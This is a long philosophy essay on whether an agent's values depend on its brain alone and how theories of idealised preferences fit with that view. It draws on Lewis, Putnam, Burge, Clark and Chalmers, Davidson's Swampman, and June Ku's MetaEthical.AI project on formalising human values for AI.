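# Whether an agent's values depend on its brain alone, and what may enter its idealised preferences

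## Values, brains and idealised preferences: the background

Whether a person has a headache plausibly depends only on her brain, while whether she is an aunt depends on her siblings. According to the brain-only thesis, what she cares about is like the headache in this respect: two agents whose brains are in exactly the same state have exactly the same values, whatever their surroundings or history. Many philosophers hold that a person's values are what she would want after thinking well with the facts in front of her, rather than what she happens to want now. This idea is hard to reconcile with the seemingly obvious brain-only thesis, because most of the facts lie outside her brain.

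### Caring about something, and its being good

"Values" here means what an agent cares about, as a psychological fact about that agent. Paul de Font-Reaulx uses the word this way in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) and invites readers to substitute "desire" or "preference". He includes attitudes to things a person has never thought about. For example, he has never found a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values its absence because that is how he would judge the matter if it came up. A person therefore has far more values than she has ever expressed or noticed.

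What an agent values is a separate question from what is in fact valuable. A man may care more about his family's honour than about his sister's happiness, whether or not honour is worth more. Philosophers also make a dependence claim about what is valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, there can be no ethical difference between two actions or states of affairs without some natural difference between them. But that natural difference can lie anywhere in the world, not just in the agent's brain. Someone can accept this claim and reject the brain-only thesis, or the other way round.

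What a person cares about can also differ from what is good for her. A donor may want a coral reef to survive long after her death, and it is hard to see how the reef's survival makes her own life go better. Sleep is good for teenagers even when they don't care about it. The two notions are easily confused because subjectivists about the good define what is good for a person through her attitudes. In the standard version, as the philosopher Dale Dorsey summarises it, my good depends on what I would desire with, say, full information or full experience, and not on what I desire now. Many of the methods for idealising preferences come from these theories, so the arguments about them matter to the brain-only thesis as well. But a defender of the thesis only has to say what the agent cares about, not whether getting it would benefit anyone.

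### Credences, utilities and kinds of preference

Decision theorists describe an agent by what it believes and what it prefers. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it will probably rain might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In a "cardinal" utility function, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too. Suppose a traveller's utilities are 10 for a window seat, 4 for an aisle seat and 0 for a middle seat. A coin toss between window and middle is worth 5 to him, the average of 10 and 0, so he would give up a certain aisle seat for the toss. If the aisle seat were worth 6, he would keep it, even though he would still rank the three seats in the same order.

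De Font-Reaulx points out that a utility function doesn't represent the reasons behind a preference. It can show that Miriam, a character in his example, prefers getting the flu vaccine to not getting it, but not that she does so because she wants to avoid flu. Her preference for the vaccine is instrumental, a preference for something as a means. Her aversion to flu is closer to a final preference, one she has for its own sake, though perhaps not fully final. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume on a man who exercises for his health, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no further reason for hating pain.

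Instrumental preferences shift with beliefs, as his formula for them shows. The value of a means is the difference the agent thinks it makes to the chances of what she cares about, weighted by how much she cares about it. Suppose Miriam thinks that the vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 0.3 to 0.1, and that flu is 50 units worse than no flu. The vaccine is then worth 0.2 times 50, or 10 units, to her. If she learns that she is already immune, its value drops to zero, though her final preferences stay the same. Much of the argument over the brain-only thesis is about whether a fact from outside the brain changes only instrumental preferences or also changes final ones.

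People also have higher-order preferences, which concern their own wants or ways of deciding. A woman may want to outdo her brother at everything and wish she didn't want to. A man who never buys anything expensive on the day he first sees it is applying a standard for how to decide. June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, has tried to define human values in computer code, and such standards are central to her account. In her replies to readers of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), she distinguishes decisions about what to value, or how to decide, from ordinary decisions about what to do.

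### Supervenience and the duplicate test

The technical word in the brain-only thesis is "supervene". One set of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) is a forger so skilled that her copy of El Greco's *A View of Toledo* matches the original down to the last molecule. The copy must then have the same shape, the same weight and the same arrangement of colours. It need not fetch the same price at Sotheby's, and El Greco did not paint it. So the arrangement of colours supervenes on the painting's physical make-up, while price and authorship do not. (Whether the copy must be equally beautiful is a matter on which people disagree.)

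The definition requires that there *can* be no difference. Philosophers distinguish several strengths of "can", but a coincidence is not enough on any of them. If every perfect forgery happened to sell for the price of its original, price would still not supervene on paint. The relation also need not hold in reverse. The brain-only thesis allows two people with rather different brains to both love their dogs, but rules out people with the same brain having different loves. A supervenience claim describes what varies with what, and leaves open why. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records an early worry that supervenience might only be a sign that one thing determines another, rather than the determining relation itself.

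To test whether a property depends on the brain alone, imagine two identical brains in different places and ask whether the property can differ between them. Suppose Karin is in a kitchen in Bergen and her duplicate is in another kitchen far away. Both have a headache. Both are certain that they turned the oven off, but only Karin did, so being certain passes the test and being right fails it. Being an aunt also fails, since the duplicate may have no siblings. Both prefer tea to coffee, so wanting seems to pass, but philosophers of mind have disputed at length whether the two mean the same stuff by "tea".

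Two agents with identical brains but different values would refute the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this form of argument, which the philosopher Brian McLaughlin calls "argument by appeal to a false implied supervenience thesis". If facts of one kind reduce to facts of another, the first supervene on the second, so an opponent can skip the details of the reduction and look for two cases that match in the second kind of fact but differ in the first. This is the quickest way to attack the claim that a person's values are nothing over and above facts about her brain. Failure to find such a pair would not prove the reduction, since supervenience can hold without reduction.

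### Why present preferences are not enough

If values were simply present preferences, the thesis would face only the question about tea. Many philosophers think present preferences are a poor guide to what a person cares about.

Suppose Tomas wants to sell his late mother's piano. He wrongly believes that the soundboard is cracked beyond repair, and he decided to sell four days after the funeral, with her flat to clear by the weekend. He also wants his daughter to learn to play, and he has always thought badly of people who get rid of their family's things. If someone asks him on Friday, he will sincerely say that he wants the piano gone. His answer is not a very good account of what he cares about, and in a year he might well agree.

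His mistake about the soundboard is easy to deal with, because once someone tells him the truth, his wish to sell may vanish without any change in his final preferences. De Font-Reaulx ends with a similar case, in which a person values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the person's actual want or the corrected one should count.

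Haste and conflict are deeper problems. With more time, Tomas might discover that he does not care about music at all and had been thinking of piano lessons out of guilt. And if he wants both an uncluttered life and a house with his mother's things in it, each for its own sake, no fact about soundboards settles which should give way. His higher-order standards are the natural place to look for an answer. Ku takes this view in the discussion of her *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021). She accepts that biases, such as those that come from competing for status, shape people's moral views a good deal, and concludes that conscious desires count for little unless they are endorsed by the standards people implicitly use in reflection.

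Idealised preferences are the preferences an agent would have if its reasoning, information or reflection were improved in some stated way. Philosophers who idealise have to choose the improvement, because different improvements may lead to different preferences. For example, telling Tomas about the soundboard and giving him a year to think may leave him wanting different things. David Enoch notes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that many philosophers take normative truths to consist in facts about our responses, but that they usually privilege some responses rather than counting all our actual ones.

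A fair objection to this practice is that if a person's values just are certain responses of hers, it is unclear what makes some responses better than others. A cook checks that her kitchen scale reads zero because the flour has a weight whatever the scale shows, but here there is nothing independent for the better responses to match. Where values are facts about the agent, one can answer that the agent's own standards make some responses better. Tomas himself, for example, regards the week of a funeral as a bad time to decide anything. This answer seems right where Tomas has such standards, but he may have none that settle how long to reflect, or in whose company.

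### The puzzle

The trouble for the brain-only thesis comes in three steps.

1. Values seem to belong to the agent. If someone moved Tomas in his sleep to a perfect copy of his flat in another city, he would not wake up caring about different things.
2. Idealisation seems to need the world. To correct his mistake, Tomas needs a fact about a piano. To think for a year, he needs a year, and a year has conversations in it, and books, and his daughter's first lessons.
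3. So either the brain does not fix an agent's idealised preferences, or the idealisation must somehow keep the world out.

Suppose Tomas has a duplicate whose piano really is beyond repair. If each man learns the truth about his own piano, Tomas will keep his and the duplicate will sell. This difference need not worry a defender of the thesis, because both men may still want music in the house, and they differ only over the means.

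But suppose Tomas and his duplicate now reflect for a year. Tomas spends it near an aunt who plays Schubert every evening. His duplicate spends it with a friend who has given away nearly everything he owned and is happier for it. Nobody tells either of them anything false. By the end, Tomas loves music and his duplicate wants to own very little, each for its own sake. If both years count as good reflection, two brains that started in the same state have ended with different final preferences, and we can no longer explain the difference as one of means.

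Excluding the outside world has drawbacks too. A brain that reflects in isolation keeps its false belief about the soundboard, and correcting errors of that kind was a large part of the reason for idealising. Isolation also has effects of its own, since spending a year alone in silence changes people.

The puzzle has force only if an agent's values *consist in* its idealised preferences, which is the stronger kind of view and the kind that Enoch describes. If idealised preferences are merely evidence of values, Tomas may have loved music all along, and the year with his aunt only revealed it. His duplicate then loved music too and drew the wrong conclusion from his own year, so the two men's values never differed. This explanation is believable for someone whose deeper preferences were already settled. For someone as divided as Tomas, it requires a hidden answer that existed before he began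 reflecting, and it is not obvious that there was one.

Ku's MetaEthical.AI project makes the puzzle practical, because its idealisation has to be exact enough to run as a program. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku sets out to construct an ethical goal function for AI, a mathematical statement of what an AI should aim at. She sets engineering limits aside by assuming that the computer has no limits on its power and already holds a full, fine-grained description of what causes what in the world, adult human brains included. The program would first match each brain with a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of credences, preferences and rules for updating and choosing. From this it would compute what *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* calls the brain's "rational utility function". This is roughly the utility function the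 brain would arrive at if it decided better by its own higher-order criteria and nothing unrelated distorted its values along the way. A further rule would combine the results for different people. Ku hopes for an AI that serves this idealised version of human values rather than those values exactly as they now stand. Each person's part of the calculation starts from that person's brain, but Ku grants in her replies to readers that a brain's future has to be simulated in some specific circumstance, which "brings its own influences". Her remedy is to simulate all the possible continuations and weight them, so whether the brain alone settles the outcome depends on where the weights come from.

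## The brain-only thesis stated exactly

To say whether the weights on a brain's possible futures come from that brain, we need to know what belongs to the brain and which agents the thesis compares. As a formula, the thesis is short:

*For all agents x and y, if brain(x) = brain(y), then values(x) = values(y).*

Here brain(x) stands for the complete physical state of x's brain at a given moment, and values(x) for everything x cares about at that moment, and how much. The formula holds exactly when some function f takes each brain state to a single set of values, so that values(x) = f(brain(x)) with no other input. It leaves open which function f is. One philosopher might identify Tomas's values with his wants on Friday, and another with the wants he would have after a year alone in a standard sealed room. Both make his values a function of his brain, though they may disagree about nearly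 everything he cares about.

Real people never have identical brains, and the formula puts no limit on how far the values of two *nearly* identical brains may differ. Such a limit would require what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "similarity-based" supervenience, a separate relation that neither implies the ordinary kind nor follows from it. A tiny lesion that turned a miser into a spendthrift would therefore not refute the thesis. For the same reason, values inferred from a brain scan with small errors could be badly wrong even if the thesis were true.

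The thesis also differs from physicalism, roughly the view that the physical facts settle everything. As the encyclopedia explains, philosophers who define physicalism through supervenience usually compare whole worlds rather than individuals, because what a person's thoughts are about may depend on her surroundings. So a physicalist can hold that an agent's values depend on more than its brain, as long as the other facts they depend on are also physical.

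### Which agents to compare

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim distinguished a weak and a strong form of supervenience. Both use the idea of a possible world, a complete way that things might have been. Applied to values, they come to this:

- Weak: within any one possible world, agents with identical brains have identical values.
- Strong: agents with identical brains have identical values, even if they live in different possible worlds.

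The weak form is too weak to answer the questions people want to ask, such as whether Tomas would care about the same things tonight if his aunt had moved in next door this afternoon and he had not yet noticed. Answering that requires comparing Tomas across two possible worlds. The weak form allows his values to differ between them even if his brain does not, as long as everyone with the same brain in the same world has the same values.

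Without any restriction, though, the strong form is false because it leaves out the laws of nature. Imagine a brain that matches Tomas's molecule for molecule, in a world where sodium ions don't cross cell membranes as they do here. Its neurons won't fire in the same way, and it won't be thinking about pianos. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), the philosopher David Lewis makes the general point that what causes what depends on the laws of nature. This point applies especially to a thesis about how a brain would respond to reflection, since a response is a causal process. The physical state alone does not fix the response, but the state and the laws together might.

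The sensible version therefore compares agents across all the worlds that share our laws of nature. Philosophers call this "nomological" supervenience, from the Greek word for law. In full:

*For all worlds v and w with our laws of nature, and all agents x in v and y in w, if brain(x in v) = brain(y in w), then values(x in v) = values(y in w).*

A dualist can accept this, since she may believe in laws that tie minds to brains. So the thesis does not depend on whether a physical copy of a person could lack consciousness under different laws.

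The laws of nature lie outside Tomas's head, but holding them fixed does not let in an external fact in the sense that matters here, which is a fact that can differ between duplicates. Both sides of the dispute over whether Tomas's aunt bears on his values assume the same laws of nature.

The laws also explain how the weak form could be true of a brain's responses when the unrestricted strong form is false. Mark Moyer argues in *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong* (2008) that the two forms are equivalent for a large class of properties. For intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of what is around it, he argues that we can take any two things from different worlds and imagine exact copies of both in a third. If the originals violate the strong form, the copies violate the weak one. But if the originals were under different laws, at least one copy must be under new laws, and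 it may respond differently from its original. Holding the laws fixed removes this problem, so it hardly matters whether we imagine Tomas's duplicate in another possible world or elsewhere in this one.

### What goes into the base

The left-hand side of the formula, the base, could include more or less. With a bigger base, fewer pairs of agents count as duplicates, so the thesis is safer but less interesting. If the base were an agent's brain, body, home and entire past, almost no two agents would match, and we would learn little from agreement among those that did. The version at issue here includes only the brain's dispositions and its state at one moment, and leaves out the rest of the body, the surroundings and the past.

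Dispositions are tendencies to respond in particular ways to stimuli, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. The base must include them because very little of what a person cares about is active in her mind at any moment. Tomas still cares about his daughter when he is asleep, and de Font-Reaulx cares whether there is a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never found one there.

The thesis can leave out the body, even though the body greatly affects what people want, because it does so by changing the brain. An empty stomach, for example, makes food more attractive by sending hormones and nerve signals to the brain. If two people's brains are in the same state at noon but one is about to receive a hunger signal, the two people want the same things at noon and different things a minute later, when their brains also differ.

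### Whether dispositions are the brain's own

Lewis holds that exact intrinsic duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions. If he is right, the base can include a brain's dispositions without bringing in its surroundings. He imagines a sorcerer who takes a liking to one fragile glass off a production line and resolves that, if anyone ever strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell to stop it from breaking. Because of the sorcerer, the glass would not break if struck. But it is exactly like every other glass off the line, so it is just as fragile as they are.

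This matters because philosophers usually state idealised preferences as conditionals, as what someone *would* want *if* she reflected. Suppose Tomas's brother-in-law plans to slip him a drug that kills all interest in music the moment he starts to reconsider the piano. Tomas's duplicate has no such relative. If both men reflected, Tomas would end up wanting to sell the piano and his duplicate might not, though their brains are identical today. A theory that equates a person's values with what she would want if she reflected therefore contradicts the brain-only thesis, even before it specifies what good reflection involves. A theory that appeals to dispositions avoids this problem, because the two men have the same dispositions.

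Lewis's repair for the glass is to look for a property B that underlies its fragility. The glass is fragile because, if someone struck it *and it kept B*, B and the blow together would cause it to break. This repair is harder to apply to Tomas, because reflection works by changing the brain. If he kept every property that now bears on what he wants, he would learn nothing. So we have to say which changes are part of reflecting and which are interference. *Unfinkable dispositions* defines ideal conditions for such cases as those in which the object is subject to the actual laws of nature and nothing outside it is present that would remove the disposition when tested or block its effect. The brother-in-law's drug clearly violates the second requirement, but it is much harder to say whether an aunt who plays Schubert every evening does.

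Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. One of her examples is a key, which loses its power to open a certain door when somebody changes the lock, though the key itself stays the same. Seungbae Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies with a rival definition, which he claims is simpler than McKitrick's and fits better with the standard definitions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", including her own. He also appeals to the intuition that a thing keeps its dispositions even in a world that contains nothing else. This intuition is persuasive for a glass but less so for a key, unless we redescribe the key's power as a power to open any lock of a certain shape. A defender of McKitrick will say that this is a different power.

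The brain-only thesis does not depend on how this dispute is settled. Suppose two duplicates each do whatever their local bishop recommends. One bishop favours a fishing ban and the other opposes it, but neither man has heard his bishop's view yet. Both men have an intrinsic disposition to follow their bishop. On McKitrick's view, they may also differ in an extrinsic disposition, because only one of them is disposed to support the ban. A defender of the thesis can accept that this extrinsic disposition exists and leave it out of the base. She then has to deny that it is one of the man's values, which seems right, since he cares about doing as his bishop says and has no view yet on the ban itself.

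### Shaping values and making them what they are

A person's upbringing affects what she cares about, but it does so by affecting her brain, so the thesis allows for it. A childhood among musicians, for example, changes the brain in ways that dispose the adult to love music. The thesis implies that if a woman who grew up among accountants happened to have exactly the same brain as this adult, she would love music just as much.

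The thesis rules out a *constitutive* role for upbringing, in which the past is part of what makes something the value it is. Suppose a soldier and a cook have marks on the same part of the arm, with the skin alike down to the last cell. Both marks are scars, whatever caused them, but only the soldier's is a war wound, because a war wound must be caused in a war. On the brain-only thesis, a love of Schubert is like the scar. The opposing view holds that a love someone secretly implanted last night may not be the person's own, which makes a love of Schubert more like the war wound.

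The same distinction applies to present surroundings. Suppose Karin wants her friend to recover from an operation. The friend recovers at four o'clock, and Karin hears about it at six. Her wish is satisfied at four, although she doesn't know it yet and neither her brain nor what she wants has changed. Whether a preference is satisfied nearly always depends on facts outside the brain, and the thesis does not cover satisfaction.

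Idealisation creates a problem for this division. When Tomas and his duplicate reflected for a year in different company, the company acted on them causally. Their brains differed by the end, so the thesis allows their values to differ too. The problem arises when a theory identifies what Tomas values *today* with what he would want at the end of such a year. The influences he would meet during the year then become part of what makes his present values what they are, as well as possible causes of his later ones. Yet his brain today is the same whichever company the theory specifies.

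### "I", "here" and "now"

A simpler case seems to refute the thesis. Karin and her duplicate are both hungry, and each wants to be fed, which means that Karin wants Karin to be fed while her duplicate wants the duplicate to be fed. They want different things, so identical brains have different values.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, removes the problem by taking the object of such an attitude to be a property that the person wants to have. Philosophers had commonly taken the object of a desire to be a proposition, which Lewis understands as a set of possible worlds, such as all the worlds in which Karin is fed. On his account, Karin and her duplicate want the same thing because each wants to have the property of being fed. The account also covers ordinary wishes about the world, since to wish for an end to malaria is to want the property of living in a world without it.

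In terms of utilities, this means assigning numbers to pairs of a world and a person in it, and not to worlds alone. Suppose there is one sandwich. Karin eats it in world A and her duplicate eats it in world B. Both women have the utility function U on which being the one who eats is worth 10 and being the one who goes without is worth 0:

| | Being Karin | Being the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| World A (Karin eats) | 10 | 0 |
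| World B (the duplicate eats) | 0 | 10 |

Karin reads down her own column and prefers A, while her duplicate reads down the other and prefers B. They have the same values but will fight over the sandwich. So the thesis does not imply that duplicates would cooperate, or even want the same outcome. Anyone who hopes to combine different people's preferences, as Ku does, has to specify who each "I" refers to, because the brain state alone does not determine this.

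Lewis has reasons for using properties apart from saving the thesis. He describes two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, so each has something left to learn even though he knows every true proposition. The case works for desire too. Both gods want exactly their own world to exist, in every detail, and neither cares which god he is. If one came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than before, but there is no further proposition for him to want.

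Lewis's second reason is less useful to a defender of the thesis. He takes from the philosopher John Perry the case of Heimson, a madman who believes that he is David Hume. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to belief. Lewis concludes that the two believe the same thing, though Hume's belief is true and Heimson's is false. Otherwise, he argues, belief would depend on something besides the state of the head, and we could not use the objects of belief to describe inner states by their effects. That is close to assuming the brain-only thesis for beliefs, so it can't also serve as an argument for the thesis, whereas the example of the gods doesn't depend on any such assumption.

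"Here" and "now" work in the same way. Lewis looks forward to the end of a season of reading graduate applications, and he wants to be located in time after it ends. Two brains in the same state in different years can share that wish, though different dates would satisfy it. The method less clearly captures love for a particular person. Tomas loves one particular girl and his duplicate loves another, so he may want more than to have *a* daughter who plays the piano. Whether that makes their values different depends on what desires are about. So does the Twin Earth case, in which duplicates seem to have different substances in mind when they think of "water".

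### The argument from behaviour

The main positive argument for the thesis is that values explain what people do, and only what is inside a person can drive her behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a version of it in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which John Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. Fodor starts from the theory that thinking is computation. A computer manipulates symbols by their form, roughly their shape, regardless of whether they are true or what they refer to. If minds work like this, two thoughts can differ in content only if they involve symbols that differ in form. Any difference in form must be a difference somewhere in the machinery, so duplicates should then think and want alike.

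Fodor's example is a program by Terry Winograd that moved simulated blocks on command and discussed what it was doing. Winograd had arranged the computer's memory as it would have been with real blocks, and the program ran just as well without them. Fodor called it a "computer which dreams that it's a robot". He accepts the drastic consequence that seeing and knowing fall outside this kind of psychology, because nobody can see what isn't there or know what isn't true.

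In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), Stephen Stich defended a more general "principle of autonomy", which does not require that thinking is computation. In his view, the states that matter to psychology are those that supervene on the organism's current, internal, physical state. If someone replaced Stich with an exact physical replica, the replica would behave as he would have done. So any property that he has and the replica lacks, such as having been born in a certain year, cannot help explain behaviour.

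This is true only if we describe behaviour narrowly. When Tomas signs a bill of sale, he sells his piano. A replica of him that came into existence this morning could make the same movements, but it wouldn't be selling anything, because it owns nothing. Stich therefore restricts the principle to descriptions that an agent and its replica would share. The restriction is reasonable for a science of bodily movement, but someone who thinks that values also explain sales and promises has been given no reason to accept it.

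A more serious limit is that the argument covers only values that currently influence behaviour. On Friday, Tomas telephones the dealer because he wants to be rid of the piano. The wish he would have after a year of thought has no influence, because he does not have it yet. If his values are his idealised preferences, the premise that values explain what he does is false on that day, and the argument gives no support to the conclusion. It still supports the claim that duplicates share Tomas's *dispositions* to revise his wants, including his low opinion of decisions made in the week of a funeral, since these are inner states that explain what he does when he reflects. But these dispositions don't determine what he will have to respond to.

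### Moving the brain

Many people will find the case of Tomas, who is moved to another city in his sleep and keeps his values, more convincing than any theory of computation. A brain transplant supports the view that his values don't depend on the rest of his body either. If Tomas's brain were put into a stranger's body, the person who woke would presumably ask after Tomas's daughter, not the stranger's.

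These cases support only part of the thesis. They suggest that Tomas's present surroundings and body play no constitutive part in his values, but they don't test whether his history does, because he keeps the same past when he moves. Testing that requires two agents with identical brains and different pasts, such as Tomas and a man in whom a surgeon installed all of Tomas's wants overnight. Intuitions about such pairs differ.

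Even so, the moving case counts against some forms of idealisation. Suppose the new city is full of musicians, and that Tomas's values are what he would want after a year of reflection wherever he happens to be. The journey would then have changed his values while he slept. If that is absurd, as it seems to be, a theory of idealised preferences must specify conditions of reflection that don't vary with the agent's location.

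### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue against choosing the brain as the base. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga recalls the address from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto, like Inga, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They also imagine a twin of Otto who is identical from the skin inward but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. If the notebooks hold beliefs, the twins have different beliefs despite having identical brains.

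The case concerns belief, but it extends easily to values. Suppose that years ago Otto thought hard about whether to be honest with his sons or to spare their feelings, chose honesty and wrote it down. He has since forgotten all of this. Whenever the question comes up, he reads the page and follows it. His twin does the same, but the choice written on the twin's page is to spare their feelings.

A defender of the brain-only thesis can give the same reply about the notebook as she gave about the bishop, that both men value following their own notebooks and the entries only specify how to do so. Clark and Chalmers consider a similar reply about belief, on which Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. They answer that we could also say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, and nobody thinks this improves the explanation. The defender can add that Otto's brain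 limits which values he would take from the notebook, since he would presumably suspect a forgery if he found an instruction to be cruel. But the fact that he would reject cruelty doesn't settle the choice between honesty and kindness. If he would accept an entry favouring either one, it is hard to find the preference for honesty in his brain.

The defender could instead widen the base by replacing brain(x) in the formula with system(x), the brain together with whatever outside it serves as memory or thought. Otto and his twin would then no longer be duplicates, because their notebooks differ, so the case would not be a counterexample. But the boundary of the system would be unclear. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the notebook counts because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They also mention, with some doubt, that he consciously endorsed the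 entries in the past. If this last condition is necessary, the definition of the base reintroduces the past, because whether a notebook belongs to the system depends on history.

Widening the base changes little in the puzzle about Tomas. The wider system might include his phone and perhaps his diary, but it would not include the aunt he has yet to spend a year with or the books he has yet to read.

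## What desires are about: can their content stay inside the head?

Karin in Bergen wants a cup of tea, and so, it seems, does her duplicate. Whether they want the same thing depends on what their desires are about, which philosophers call their content. The content of a belief is how it represents the world, and the content of a desire is what would have to happen for the person to get what she wants. If the content of a desire depends on the person's surroundings, duplicates can have different values even before their preferences are idealised, and the brain-only thesis is false.

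Externalists hold that the outside world partly constitutes what our attitudes are about, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* explains. On this view, the world both causes Karin's desire and helps to make it a desire for *tea*. Philosophers often ask whether content is "in the head", but McGinn, in *Externalism Re-Formulated*, finds this too crude. If a man's brain were in his chest and determined everything he thought, his thoughts would depend on something outside his head, but nobody would call that externalism.

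### Wanting water on Twin Earth

The best-known argument for externalism comes from Hilary Putnam, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* describes it. In 1750, before anyone knows the chemistry of water, a man called Oscar lives on Earth. A distant planet, Twin Earth, matches Earth in every detail and has a duplicate of Oscar, except that its rain and lakes consist of a different liquid, XYZ. This liquid seems just like water to both men but has a different microstructure. Putnam argues that XYZ is not water, because people used the word "water" for a natural kind, a kind of thing with a hidden common nature, long before they found out that this nature was H2O. Twin Oscar has never encountered H2O, so his word "water" refers to XYZ, and Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head."

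Putnam was writing about words, but other philosophers soon extended his argument to thoughts, and it applies to desires as well. On a hot afternoon Oscar wants water and Twin Oscar wants XYZ. If someone secretly handed Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would drink it and feel better, but on this view he would not have got what he wanted. (The human body is mostly water, so the two men can't really be exact duplicates. Putnam has other examples without this flaw, in which the planets swap aluminium and molybdenum, or beeches and elms.)

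A defender of the brain-only thesis can reply that Oscar never cared about water for its own sake. He wants to stop being thirsty, and XYZ would quench his thirst just as well. The two men then differ only in their instrumental preferences. This seems right about thirst, but some desires for natural kinds aren't instrumental. Suppose Karin wants the elms in her district to survive for their own sake, though she couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Where her duplicate lives, the trees that people call "elms" are beeches. On Putnam's view, Karin has a final preference about elms and her duplicate has one about beeches.

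The earlier case of Tomas, who wakes up in another city with his values unchanged, does not count against this kind of externalism. If someone took Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, he would still be thinking about H2O when he woke, and would mistake the local liquid for it. What his thoughts are about depends on where he acquired them as well as where he is now. But Burge, another leading externalist, describes a slower change. As Oscar spends years among lakes of XYZ, his "water" thoughts gradually come to be about XYZ, and he notices nothing. If he cared about water for its own sake, he would end up caring about something else without changing his mind.

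### Wanting a cure for arthritis

In Burge's best-known example, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false because arthritis is a disease of the joints, though he doesn't know this. Burge then imagines the man, with everything inside him the same, in a community where people use the word "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. There, his belief is about this broader group of ailments, and it could be true.

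Suppose the man also wants somebody to find a cure for arthritis, and a laboratory develops a drug that works perfectly on joints and does nothing for thighs. His wish has come true in the first community, but only in part in the second. The difference comes from how other people use the word "arthritis", since he relies on experts to settle what he is talking about. Burge has similar examples about sofas and contracts, and according to *Content, Mental* he thinks that such cases cover practically every thought we can express in natural language, which would include thoughts about fairness, cruelty and consent. If two duplicates defer to their communities on what counts as consent, and the communities draw the line in different places, the two would care about different things.

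Gabriel Segal, a critic of externalism, finds it odd to say that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh has the concept of arthritis. Segal thinks the man has a concept of his own, for which English has no word, and would have had it in either community. With a desire, we can test this by asking what the man would want after a doctor corrected him. If he said he wanted a cure for whatever was wrong with his leg, he never wanted a cure for arthritis as such, and neither did his duplicate. But a man who had left money to arthritis research in memory of his mother might leave his will unchanged, and what doctors mean by the word does seem to determine what this man wants.

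Segal also points to concepts of things that don't exist, such as witches. Suppose a farmer nails a horseshoe over his door to keep witches out. His desire to keep them out explains what he does, though there are no witches to give that desire its content, and he would do the same if there were. Perhaps, then, the content that explains behaviour never comes from the surroundings, even when the thing a person has in mind exists. Most philosophers have not accepted Segal's view. *Burge, Tyler (1946–)* says that Burge's position has gone from unorthodox to orthodox, and names Segal among its remaining critics.

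### What a desire is for, and Swampman

A third kind of external fact is history. Burge suggests that it would be reasonable to distinguish a heart from a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. On teleological theories of content, desires are also distinguished by their function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept our ancestors alive and explains why we have hearts. On the version David Papineau defends, a desire is about the result that it has the biological function of bringing about. Thirst made our ancestors drink water, which kept them alive, so thirst is a desire for water. These functions need not come only from natural selection, since learning can also preserve a state because of its results.

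These theories make it hard to determine which of a desire's results is its content. Thirst led our ancestors to walk to the stream, swallow water, restore their fluids and live to have children, and all of these results helped preserve thirst. If the last one were its content, everyone who is thirsty would want children. Sexual desire raises the same problem, since many people who feel it take care not to have children.

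But a duplicate might also have no history, and this is the possibility that matters for the brain-only thesis. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys his body as he stands nearby and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a perfect physical copy of him. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and carries on writing his articles. Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise the friends, since he had never met them, or mean anything by the sounds he made, or even have thoughts. His reason was that the copy had never learned words in the presence of the things they stand for. That reason had nothing to do with evolution, but Ruth Millikan, who defends a teleological theory, came to much the same conclusion about an accidental double. She held that such a being would have no beliefs or hopes, whatever its consciousness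 was like.

If they are right, Swampman wants nothing at all, even though it has the same brain as Davidson, who wanted his dinner. This is hard to believe, because Swampman would eat that dinner hungrily, and would beg for an anaesthetic if someone operated on it. Other philosophers have been persuaded of the opposite conclusion by a similar story, in which aliens build a copy of your brain and connect it to a computer that feeds it whatever signals will keep it like yours. These philosophers find it intuitive that the copy would share your experiences, and therefore many of your thoughts. Neither copy has the relevant kind of past, so intuitions about such cases will not settle much.

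Papineau replies to the Swampman objection by comparing his theory to the discovery that water is H2O. The theory identifies what desires are in the actual world, so a creature that has never existed is no evidence against it. This reply may well save the teleological theory, but it doesn't reconcile the theory with the brain-only thesis. That thesis covers every duplicate that is possible under our laws of nature, including Swampman, however improbable he is. Anyone who accepts that selection history fixes the content of desires therefore has to reject the thesis.

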